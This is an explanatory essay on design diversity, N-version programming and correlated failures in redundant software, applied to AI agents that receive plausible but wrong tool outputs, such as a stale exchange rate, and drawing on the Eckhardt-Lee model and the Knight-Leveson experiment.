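# Design diversity, acceptance tests and correlated failures as defenses against wrong-but-valid tool outputs

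## Wrong-but-valid tool outputs and the idea of checking them by redundancy

Design diversity is the practice of giving one job to several components built differently, so that a mistake in one is less likely to be in the others. Software engineers proposed it in the 1970s, and makers of aircraft and railway signalling later adopted it. A second defense from the same decade is the *acceptance test*, a check that a system runs on a result before using it. Both are meant to guard against results that look right but are not. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, or tools, and acting on the results, now face this problem daily. A tool can return a *wrong-but-valid output*, which has the expected format and raises no error but is false or unsuitable for the task.

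### What a format check can and cannot catch

In a tool call, the model writes a request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the output to the text the model uses to work out its next step. Tools in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside systems, can query a database, call another organisation's service or perform a computation.

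Suppose an agent must convert a €10,000 invoice into dollars. The contract calls for the European Central Bank (ECB) reference rate of 1 January 2020 or, if the bank published none that day, the next one it published. The agent asks an exchange-rate service for the 1 January rate, receives 1.1234 dollars to the euro, and bills $11,234. But 1.1234 is the rate of 31 December 2019. According to the ECB's *Euro foreign exchange reference rates*, the bank updates its rates only on working days, and 1 January is not one, so the service returned the most recent earlier rate.

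The invoice is invented, but the substitution is real. A user of Frankfurter, a free exchange-rate service, reported it on GitHub and noted that it seemed to affect every request for the first of January. Frankfurter's front page also advertises a connection for AI agents.

A *schema* is a machine-readable description of which fields a result has and what type of value each one holds. The 2025 edition of the Model Context Protocol lets a tool publish an output schema so that software can validate results against it. A schema for exchange rates might require a three-letter currency code and a positive number. The figure 1.1234 passes, as would almost any other wrong rate. A programmer could catch a misplaced decimal point by adding limits, say 0.8 to 1.6 dollars, but yesterday's rate would still fall within any limits set without already knowing today's rate.

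Error messages are no better a guide. According to the documentation site mcpindotnet, a tool can report trouble either through a protocol error, for instance when the request names an unknown tool, or through an ordinary result with an error flag set. Both require some code to detect the problem. Here the service had no error to detect, because its programmers had designed it to return the previous working day's figures for a closing day.

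Recent work on agents calls much the same thing a *silent error*. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a result that differs from the correct one in a way that matters to the task, but is plausible, valid under the schema and free of any failure signal. In the paper's tests, such errors roughly halved the task success of ten language models. Its error types include "temporal staleness", the reuse of a value that was once right but is now out of date, which is close to what happened to the invoice. The benchmark omits this type because an agent can recognise a stale value only with evidence about dates, which the setup did not supply. The invoice agent also lacks that evidence if its tool returns only the rate. If the tool returns the rate's date as well, the agent can detect the substitution by comparing that date with the one requested.

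*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) treats an output as critically wrong only when it is far enough from the true value to worsen the finished task, so 1.1234 would not be critically wrong for a traveller planning a holiday budget. The paper also separates three sources of error: the input to the tool, the context in which the agent calls it, and the tool itself. The invoice agent sent a well-formed date but did not specify what the contract required on a closing day, so one could fairly blame either the context or the tool.

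### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A *failure* is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error.

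In the exchange-rate service, the fault is the rule that silently substitutes one day's rate for another. It lies dormant on working days, and a request for a closing day activates it. The error is the December rate held in memory as the answer to a request for January's rate. The failure occurs when the service returns that rate. A component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on that component, so the wrong rate introduces an error into the agent's working state, and the agent's failure is to bill the customer the wrong amount. A defense can break this chain when the service passes the rate to the agent, before it reaches the bill.

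It is debatable whether the substitution is a fault, because the behavior is deliberate. A reply to the bug report on GitHub explained that 1 January is a closing day, so the service returns the data of 31 December. The behavior is also documented in at least one place, a note accompanying omniload, a program that loads data from Frankfurter and other sources, which says that a weekend date defaults to the previous Friday. Avižienis and colleagues allow for such cases. They define failure by what the system is for, which the written specification may describe badly, and they accept that people may disagree about whether a failure has occurred and recognise it only from its consequences. The definition of a wrong-but-valid output should therefore include "unsuitable for the task" as well as "false".

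Older and newer papers also use "silent" in opposite senses. In the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, a silent failure means the system delivers nothing. They would call the exchange-rate case an unsignaled content failure, because the content is wrong and no warning comes with it.

### Why copies are not enough

The oldest protection against a failing component is a spare. Identical copies protect well against hardware failures because chips wear out at different times and for separate physical reasons. If a memory chip in one computer burns out, a second computer of the same make will probably still be working.

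Identical copies of a component protect poorly against design faults. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that copying a component also copies its design faults, so if every copy receives the same input, they all fail together. Three requests to the same exchange-rate service return 1.1234 three times. A request through omniload, which takes its figures from that service, adds a fourth vote but no new information.

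The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, showed how identical backups can fail together. The rocket carried two units for measuring its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both units tried to convert a number linked to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. The number was too large. Engineers had carried the software over almost unchanged from Ariane 4, whose early flight path produced much lower horizontal velocities. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed one 72-millisecond data cycle later. The active unit then sent the main computer data that included a diagnostic bit pattern, which the computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles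 hard over, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. Both units were physically sound. The Board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of guarding only against random hardware failures, for which switching to an identical spare is a sensible response.

Copies sometimes help against software faults. Many bugs appear only in a particular internal state, after an unlucky sequence of events, and a second copy running slightly out of step may not be in that state. Littlewood and colleagues cite records showing that Tandem computers, which ran two loosely coupled copies of the same software, tolerated 82 percent of the failures that software caused. But the fault in the exchange-rate service appears every time someone asks about a closing day, so protecting against it requires a program with a different design.

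### N-version programming

Design diversity assumes that several different designs are more reliable together than one alone. Littlewood and colleagues credit Charles Babbage as probably the first to recommend using two computers, which then meant people who did calculations. In 1977 and 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis developed the idea into a software method called *N-version programming*. Several teams, working without contact, each write a complete program, or *version*, from the same specification, preferably with different algorithms and programming languages. All the versions run on the same input, and a *voter* compares their results and passes on the one that most of them share.

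Besides describing the job, the specification must define *cross-check points*, where every version stops and hands over certain intermediate values. It must also define the format of those values, how to compare them, and what happens if they disagree. Three versions of a rate-lookup program might have one cross-check point after choosing the day whose rate they will use and another after fetching the rate. If one version chooses 31 December and the other two choose 2 January, the voter detects the differing date before any version fetches a rate.

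Chen and Avižienis conjectured that separate programming efforts would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults in two or more versions. The specification is the most obvious weak point because every team works from it. If it requires using the previous working day's rate when the requested day has none, three careful teams will write programs that all return 1.1234.

The main alternative from the same period, the *recovery block*, runs one version at a time and checks its result with an acceptance test. If the result fails, the block restores the earlier state and tries another version.

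### What voting promises

The case for voting rests on a short calculation. Let each of three versions fail on a given input with probability *p*, and let the failures be independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that another fails. The vote goes wrong if at least two versions fail. There are three ways to choose the two that fail while the third works, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three fail with probability *p*³. The total is

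3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

With *p* = 0.01 this comes to 0.000298, so three programs that each fail on one input in a hundred would together fail on about one in 3,400.

The formula is older than N-version programming. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, derived it for hardware, in terms of the probability that a module works, and credited the basic scheme to John von Neumann. Voting pays best where the components are already good:

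| Failure probability of one version | Failure probability of the vote | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | none, slightly worse |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 3.6 times |
| 0.01 | 0.000298 | 34 times |
| 0.001 | 0.000003 | 334 times |

The size of the units being tripled matters for the same reason. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer with a 37 percent chance of completing its mission. By their formula, tripling the whole computer would lower that chance to about 31 percent. Dividing it into 60 modules and tripling each one raises the chance to 95 percent.

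These figures depend on three assumptions. One is that the voter never fails. If a single voter failed on one input in a thousand, the 0.0003 would rise to about 0.0013, and the voter would cause most of the remaining failures. Lyons and Vanderkulk also assumed that outputs have only two possible values, so two wrong modules always agree. Exchange rates have many possible values, so two failed versions may well return different wrong numbers. The voter then finds no majority and can at least report the problem.

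The remaining assumption is that the versions fail independently. The terms *p*² and *p*³ come from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if this assumption holds. Suppose that each version still fails on one input in a hundred, but that a tenth of those failures come from a cause common to all three, such as an ambiguous sentence in the specification. The vote then fails with a probability of about 0.0012, four times the figure for independent failures. The common cause accounts for 0.001 of that, so improving the versions in every other respect would hardly help.

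Littlewood and colleagues warn that writers on diversity use "independent" loosely. Teams can work independently and still produce programs whose failures are not statistically independent. The formula requires statistical independence, and later experiments with human programmers found evidence against it.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

Voting among three versions detects a wrong result and replaces it, whereas comparing two versions can only detect it. Lecture notes from Florida State University explain this using hardware modules. If two modules differ, one of them must be wrong, but nothing indicates which, whereas with three the odd one out is most likely at fault. For an agent with two exchange-rate services, a mismatch is therefore a reason to stop, ask a person or look for further evidence. Sun and colleagues also list conflicting tools among the cues that can reveal an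 error when no error message does.

Detection alone can be safer than voting. If *p* = 0.01 again and failures are independent, an agent that consults two services and proceeds only when they agree will accept a wrong rate at most once in 10,000 requests, since both services must fail and return the same wrong number. An agent that takes the majority of three could accept one up to three times in 10,000. But the first agent halts on about one request in fifty, while the voting agent almost always has an answer. The better choice depends on how much a wrong bill costs compared with a late one.

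Disagreement can also be a false alarm. Frankfurter's figures are reference rates, which its sources publish once or a few times a day, so a bank's live quote will differ from them even when both are right. The agent therefore needs to allow some tolerance. But rates on neighbouring days often differ by less than one percent, and with a tolerance of one percent, it would accept the December figure.

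From 28 November 2018 to 24 January 2019, some of the ECB's PDF files of historical rates contained incorrect figures, while the same rates in its HTML, CSV and XML files were correct. An agent that compared a faulty PDF with the CSV file would have found a mismatch but could not have told which file was right. Checking the XML file as well would have given a two-to-one majority for the correct figures. If the error had been in the data the bank uses to produce all four formats, every file would have contained it and the agent would have found no mismatch.

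## Probability models of why separately written programs fail together

Two programs can fail together even if they share no data source and their specification is flawless. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so teams that never meet still tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this effect mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, using probability theory, for NASA, which was considering redundant software for flight control. They proved that even programs developed completely separately can't be assumed to fail independently.

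### A random input and a random program

The model has two sources of randomness. The first is the next input, *X*, which takes each possible value *x* with a fixed probability that reflects how people use the program. For an exchange-rate service, *X* would be the requested date.

Second, the program itself is random. Eckhardt and Lee imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification, and treat writing one as a random draw from that population, with some programs more likely to be drawn than others. Nobody could list the population, but it gives "separate development" an exact meaning, namely that the two teams' programs are independent draws.

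The difficulty function, *θ*(*x*), is the probability that a program drawn at random from the population fails on the input *x*. If 30 percent of the programs return a wrong rate for 1 January, then *θ*(1 January) = 0.3. Eckhardt and Lee called this function the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers renamed it the difficulty function.

The derivation takes four steps. Start with one random program and one random input. The probability of failure is the average difficulty, with each input weighted by its probability:

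P(one program fails) = E[*θ*(*X*)].

Now draw two programs and give both the same known input *x*. Because the draws are independent, the failure of one has no bearing on the failure of the other, and the probabilities multiply:

P(both fail on *x*) = *θ*(*x*) × *θ*(*x*) = *θ*(*x*)².

In practice nobody knows the next input in advance, so average over all of them:

P(both fail) = E[*θ*(*X*)²].

Finally, the variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging that definition gives the main result:

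P(both fail) = (E[*θ*(*X*)])² + Var(*θ*(*X*)).

The first term on the right is the independence prediction, the square of one program's failure probability. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs. Because a variance is never negative, two programs fail together on average at least as often as independence predicts. The actual and predicted rates are equal only if all inputs that can occur are equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

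It may seem odd that programs can fail independently on every single input and yet not fail independently overall. The explanation is that a failure gives away something about the input. Someone who sees one program fail, without seeing the input, should conclude that the input was probably a hard one, and the other program is likely to fail on a hard input too. In symbols,

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[*θ*(*X*)] + Var(*θ*(*X*)) / E[*θ*(*X*)].

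Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. The two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, although neither coin affects the other.

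Making every program more reliable doesn't remove the effect, which comes from variation in difficulty between inputs, whatever the average difficulty. Suppose that most inputs cause no program to fail, while a small portion each cause a few percent of programs to fail. Failures are then rare, but they all fall on the same small group of inputs, so assuming independence greatly underestimates how often programs fail together.

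### Five inputs and four programs

Littlewood and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. It has five possible inputs and four programs that could result from the specification. A team writes program 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probability 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.3, respectively.

| Input | Probability of the input | Programs that fail on it | Difficulty *θ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | none | 0 |
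| 2 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 2, 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 4 | 0.3 |

The difficulty of an input is the total probability of the programs that fail on it. Multiplying each difficulty by the probability of its input and adding the results gives a failure probability of 0.0058 for a single program. Squaring the difficulties first gives the probability that two programs fail together, which is 0.0037. If the programs failed independently, this probability would be 0.0058², or 0.0000336, which is lower by a factor of about 110.

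The second program still cuts the failure probability by about a third, but when the first program fails, the second also fails with probability 0.64. Inputs 3 and 4 account for nearly all of that probability. The chance that the next input is one of these two is below 1 percent, but if a program has just failed, the chance that its input was one of them is about 96 percent.

### What happens to the vote

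The probability that both versions fail is the right measure for a *one-out-of-two* system, which works as long as either version works. One example is a nuclear reactor with two separate channels, each able to trigger a shutdown. An agent that consults two tools and acts only if they agree is roughly such a system too.

For a majority vote among three versions, the formula 3*p*² − 2*p*³ still holds for each input separately, with *θ*(*x*) in place of *p*. The vote's overall failure probability is the average of this value over inputs. Voting helps on inputs that fewer than half of all programmers would handle incorrectly and does harm when more than half would, because then at least two of the three versions are usually wrong.

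Inputs 3 and 4 in the table, with difficulties of 0.6 and 0.7, are of the harmful kind. A majority of three programs from that population fails with probability 0.0063, slightly more than the 0.0058 for one program alone. As more versions are added, the probability rises towards 0.0085, the combined probability of inputs 3 and 4. If the programs failed independently, their low individual failure rate would make them ideal candidates for voting.

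Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of input difficulty, so they explored hypothetical distributions. In the one they thought most realistic, no program fails on 98.98 percent of inputs, no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail, and the average program fails on 2 of every 10,000 inputs. A vote among five versions then reduces failures about a hundredfold, but if versions failed independently, the reduction would be more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas 5 would be enough if failures were independent.

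In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a few inputs each make half or more of all programmers' versions fail, so adding versions cannot bring the failure rate below five per million inputs. In a third, the failure rate is lowest with seven versions, and adding an eighth and ninth increases it. They also proved that if no input makes more than half of all programmers' versions fail, voting is on average at least as good as using one version.

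They assumed a perfect voter and counted any majority of failed versions as a system failure, whether or not the wrong outputs matched. They thought this was fair for flight control, because a computer that detects disagreement between its versions in the air may have no safe backup to hand control to. An agent, however, can usually stop and ask when its versions disagree.

### Forcing the versions to differ

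The pessimistic result assumes that all versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let versions come from different populations. For example, a project manager might require two teams to use different languages, algorithms or testing regimes, which engineers call forced diversity. Each set of requirements, or method, makes some programs more likely to be written and others less likely, so each method has its own difficulty function.

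Call the methods *A* and *B*. If the teams still work separately, the probability that both versions fail on a known input *x* is *θ*_A(*x*)*θ*_B(*x*). Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[*θ*_A(*X*)] E[*θ*_B(*X*)] + Cov(*θ*_A(*X*), *θ*_B(*X*)).

In this formula, a covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy. When the methods are identical, the covariance equals the variance, and the formula reduces to that of Eckhardt and Lee. When it is negative, versions written by different methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the extreme case, no input that makes some programs written by one method fail makes any program written by the other fail, so the two versions never fail together even though both contain faults.

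Nobody should count on that. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify an assumption of negative covariance in a real application. Forced diversity can pay off without it, though, and the reason is a short piece of algebra. The square of *θ*_A − *θ*_B is never negative, so its average isn't either, and multiplying out gives

E[*θ*_A*θ*_B] ≤ ½(E[*θ*_A²] + E[*θ*_B²]).

The joint failure probability of a mixed pair, with one program written by method *A* and the other by method *B*, is no higher than the average of the probabilities for an *AA* pair and a *BB* pair. A manager who has no reason to prefer *AA* to *BB* should therefore choose *AB*, which is at worst equally good.

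Littlewood and Miller extended this to larger one-out-of-*n* systems, which fail only if all *n* versions fail. With five versions and three methods, *AABBC* is better than *AAABC*, and in general the best plan uses every method and spreads the versions over them as evenly as possible. This follows from the same inequality. Multiplying both sides by *θ*_A*θ*_B*θ*_C before averaging turns the left side into the failure probability of *AABBC* and the right side into the average of the failure probabilities of *AAABC* and *ABBBC*.

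These results hold only "all things being equal", which here means that swapping the roles of two methods in a pattern makes no difference, so *AAABC* must be as good as *ABBBC*. If method *B* produces much worse programs than *A*, an *AB* pair can fail more often than an *AA* pair, however different their weak spots are. Conversely, two mediocre methods that fail on different inputs can make a better pair than two good methods that fail on the same ones.

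Measurements of difficulty are scarce, but *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) reports some. It applies the mathematics to people looking for faults in a program, and defines a fault's difficulty as the probability that someone using a given method misses it. Students examined two simulated railway-signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students checked the code by reading it, and 36 tested the running program. Fifteen percent of the checkers and 94 percent of the testers missed one fault in the second program, while 81 percent of the checkers and only 28 percent of the testers missed another.

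From the miss rates for each fault, they calculated what share of faults various combinations would leave undetected:

| Who looks for faults | Missed in program 1 | Missed in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |

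In program 2 the covariance was negative, and the mixed pair did better than independence would predict. In program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, yet the mixed pair still beat two checkers, even though checkers were individually better than testers. Each program had only eight faults, so the exact percentages mean little for other software, but the results show that negative covariance can occur when people use very different methods on the same material.

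### Diversity can spoil a majority vote

The advice to develop versions with different methods does not always hold for voting systems. Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct cases in which a two-out-of-three system built with three equally reliable methods is worse than one built by using a single method three times.

Suppose that three rare inputs each occur with probability 0.001. Programs written by method *A* always fail on the first and second, programs written by *B* on the second and third, and programs written by *C* on the first and third. Any single program fails with probability 0.002, and so does a vote among three *A* programs, since all three fail on the same two inputs. A vote among one program of each kind fails with probability 0.003, because two of the three programs fail on each of the three inputs.

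The same trio would make a perfect one-out-of-three system, because no input makes all three programs fail. An agent that used three such tools and acted only when all three agreed would never accept a wrong answer, but an agent that followed the majority could do worse than with one tool. Littlewood and Miller looked for a simple rule about which mixtures are best for two-out-of-three systems and found none without conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

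### Teams that are not fully separate

Both models assume that the versions are independent draws, which is rarely true in real projects. Teams ask questions about the specification, and the manager sends the answers to everyone. They may also use the same test cases or face the same deadline. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the models to cover such common influences.

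Suppose two teams writing rate-lookup programs ask a manager how to handle closing days. With probability 0.9 the answer is clear and neither team makes a mistake. With probability 0.1 it is confusing, and each team independently has an even chance of getting closing days wrong. Each version therefore fails on a closing day with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If both teams receive the same answer, both versions fail with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. If two managers answer separately, that probability is 0.05² = 0.0025, one tenth as high.

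In this case failures are dependent even for a known input, which the earlier models rule out. Salako and Strigini show that the joint failure probability gains a third term:

P(both fail) = E[*θ*_A(*X*)] E[*θ*_B(*X*)] + Cov(*θ*_A(*X*), *θ*_B(*X*)) + the average, over inputs, of the covariance that common influences create.

The third term covers only events that affected both teams and could have gone differently in this project. If all the programmers went to similar schools and read the same textbooks, the difficulty functions already include their shared blind spots as inputs with high difficulty.

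Salako and Strigini proved that when the two development processes are statistically identical, replacing a common influence with two separate ones of the same kind never makes the pair worse on average. For example, each team could receive its own set of random test cases from the same generator instead of sharing one set. For processes that differ, the result holds if the influence affects both teams in the same direction, as a deadline extension probably would. They also showed that the argument for an *AB* pair still holds under common influences, again provided that *AA* and *BB* pairs would be equally good.

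These theorems compare a shared influence with a separate one, and do not imply that a project should simply remove a shared one. Dropping the common test cases without replacing them would make the versions more different but leave more faults in both. Likewise, correcting the specification for both teams can spread one team's view of the problem while removing a mistake that both would have made. Boeing decided against diverse application software for its 777 partly because isolating the teams would have impeded communication. Salako and Strigini regard isolating teams as a trade-off, with partial isolation as one option, and their mathematics cannot determine the best choice without numbers for the particular project.

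Some contact between teams can even reduce coincident failures. For example, a manager might let the first team choose any algorithm and then forbid the second team to use it. The teams are no longer independent, but this dependence may make an input easier for one team whenever the first team's choice has made it harder for the other.

### Averages and particular pairs

All these formulas describe an average over the programs that teams might have written. A finished system contains one particular pair, which may differ greatly from that average.

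In the five-input example, the average probability that a pair fails together is 0.0037, but no individual pair has that probability. Two independent draws from the four programs yield program 4 and a different program 42 percent of the time, and such a pair never fails together. Another 36 percent of the time, both draws come from programs 2 and 3, which fail on exactly the same inputs, so the second version adds no protection and the pair fails with probability 0.0085. The remaining pairs lie in between.

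Real programs show a similar spread. In data from an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, pairs of programs from two universities failed together on average about 30 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. However, *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) reports positively correlated failures in only 36 of the 162 pairs.

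Averages can also hide the benefit that matters most to a buyer. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical project in which a second version mainly protects against an unusually bad first one. It only halves the average failure probability, from 0.001 to 0.0005, but it lowers the failure probability that 99 percent of systems stay below by a factor of ten, from 0.01 to 0.001.

Popov and colleagues based their case for forced diversity on this kind of insurance. They start from the fact that a one-out-of-two pair never fails more often than its better member. Suppose methods *A* and *B* have probabilities *q*_A and *q*_B of producing a version whose failure probability exceeds some acceptable limit. An *AB* pair can exceed the limit only if both versions do, so if the teams work separately, the probability that the pair exceeds it is at most *q*_A*q*_B. This bound holds even if the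 worse version fails every time the better one does.

If each team instead chooses its own method, picking *A* with probability *α*, the corresponding bound is (*αq*_A + (1 − *α*)*q*_B)². If *q*_A = 0.02 and *q*_B = 0.2, method *B* is ten times as likely as *A* to yield an unacceptable version. With *α* = 0.5, the bound is then 0.0121. Requiring one version from each method lowers it to 0.004, because every pair then includes a version from the better method.

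Leaving the teams free gives a better bound only if they choose the better method often enough, namely when

*α* > 1 / (1 + √(*q*_A/*q*_B)).

In the example the threshold is 0.76, so teams that picked the better method 70 percent of the time would do worse than a manager who forced a mixture without knowing which method was better. When teams are equally likely to choose either method, forcing a mixture is never worse, whatever the values of *q*_A and *q*_B.

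A manager who knows that *A* is better faces a harder choice. Two *A* versions have a bound of 0.0004, a tenth of the mixed pair's. But these are worst cases, and a mixed pair whose members fail on different inputs may have a much lower actual risk. Popov and colleagues had no theory to predict how far real pairs depart from the worst case. Their argument also applies only to systems that need just one working version, and they expected majority voting to require more complex models.

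### Estimating difficulty in practice

The difficulty function *θ*(*x*) is rarely available for a new project. Estimating it for even one input would take many programs written separately for the same job, and a project that pays for two or three versions has far too few.

A cruder substitute is to divide inputs into classes and test each version on each class. Littlewood and colleagues suggest estimating the joint failure rate by multiplying the two versions' failure rates within each class and averaging over the classes. This estimate is normally still too low, because some inputs within a class will usually be harder than others. A regulator can therefore reject any claim of an even lower joint failure rate.

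Suppose two exchange-rate services are each wrong on 1 percent of requests. If they failed independently, both would be wrong on one request in 10,000. But suppose testing shows that all the errors fall on closing days, which make up 3 percent of requests, so each service is wrong on a third of requests on those days. If the services fail independently within closing days, both are wrong on 0.03 × (1/3)² of all requests, or one in 300. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote among three such services would fail on about 0.8 percent of requests, hardly better than a single service, while independence across all requests would predict 0.03 percent.

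Even the figure of one in 300 is calculated as if all closing days were equally hard. If both services handle weekends correctly and fail on every public holiday, they fail together on one request in 100, which is as often as each one fails. Grouping also lowered the estimate in the railway-signalling data. With the planted faults sorted into just two classes, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two code checkers would miss 20.7 percent of them. The fault-by-fault calculation gave 24.4 percent.

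## Controlled experiments with human programmers

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that separately written programs will tend to fail together, but not how often real programs do. Measuring that requires many programs written for the same job, run on the same inputs and checked against known answers. No experiment before the mid-1980s had measured it conclusively. In two early experiments with pairs of programs, the researchers treated any output the two programs agreed on as correct, so they could have missed a mistake that both programs made.

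John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California at Irvine designed an experiment to test directly whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) rejected that assumption by a very wide margin. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the test on programs written by AI and also rejected the assumption.

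### The launch interceptor problem

The students had to write the decision-making part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points on a plane, which represent radar echoes, and checks them against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. Other inputs specify which conditions matter and whether to join them by "and" or by "or". The program then fills a 15-by-15 table with true and false values, reduces the table to a list of 15 values, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The table, the list and the decision make 225 + 15 + 1 = 241 bits of output.

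Twenty-seven students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other but let them consult any reference books. Students emailed their questions about the specification, and if a question revealed a general flaw, everyone received the answer. There were few questions, because the Research Triangle Institute had already used the problem in a smaller experiment, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities found in that experiment. They also gave every student the same function for comparing decimal numbers, because rounding differences in the earlier study had made correct programs appear to disagree.

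To enter the experiment, a version had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases, with a different set for each version. A common set would have filtered the same faults out of every version, including the shared faults that the experiment was designed to detect.

Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program, which was a translation of one that the Research Triangle Institute had run on several million test cases. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output bits differed from the reference. Every input represented an unusual radar event, and Knight and Leveson estimated that a million such events, at one every ten minutes, would amount to about 20 years of service. A mistake common to the reference and all 27 versions would have escaped detection, so if anything the experiment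 undercounted shared failures.

### One million inputs

Individually the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. Most did better than their authors had guessed. But the failures overlapped, on two inputs as many as eight versions deep:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 983,539 |
| 1 | 15,206 |
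| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Knight and Leveson published the rows for two or more failed versions, and the first two rows follow from their failure counts for each version. In total, 1,255 inputs caused two or more versions to fail.

To find how many to expect by chance, let *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ be the failure rates of the versions. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on an input is

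P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)].

The probability that two or more versions fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the published failure counts, this is 0.000127, or 127 inputs in a million, a tenth of the number observed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gets the same figure. Based on the same counts, fewer than one input in the million should have caused three or more versions to fail, but 704 did.

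Chance variation can't explain a gap of that size. If the programs failed independently, the count of multiple failures would have a standard deviation of about 11, the square root of the predicted 127. Knight and Leveson calculated that the observed count was 100.51 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

What this does to a majority vote follows from the table. If *k* of the 27 versions fail on an input, the number of three-version systems that contain at least two of them is

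C(*k*, 2) × (27 − *k*) + C(*k*, 3),

where C(*k*, 2) is the number of ways to choose two items from *k*. An input that defeats two versions therefore spoils 25 of the 2,925 possible triples, and one that defeats eight spoils 588. Adding up over all inputs and dividing by 2,925 gives the average failure rate of a triple:

| System | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | 702 |
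| Three versions voting, as observed | 36.7 |
| Three versions voting, if failures were independent | 1.1 |

So voting cut failures by a factor of about 19, which many engineers would welcome. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been about 640. Someone who measured the single versions accurately and then assumed independence would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

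Even the factor of 19 is due in good part to one bad program, version 22. It failed 9,656 times, more than the other 26 versions combined, but two better versions usually outvoted it.

Some pairs of versions gave almost no protection. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Version 7, also from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine versions failed on the same 71. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities. This counts against the explanation they expected critics to suspect, that students at one university had learned the same habits from the same teachers.

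### The same mistake and different mistakes

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. In a typical unshared fault, the programmer typed `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`. The 200 acceptance cases did not catch this error, which caused 1,297 failures in a million runs.

The shared faults were subtler. Several conditions require the program to compare two angles, and four students compared their cosines instead. This works in exact arithmetic, because a larger angle between 0 and 180 degrees always has a smaller cosine. But the cosine hardly changes near the ends of that range. The cosines of 0.05 and 0.1 degrees agree to five decimal places, so a comparison of limited precision may treat two different angles as equal. This fault made the affected versions fail on between 71 and 206 inputs.

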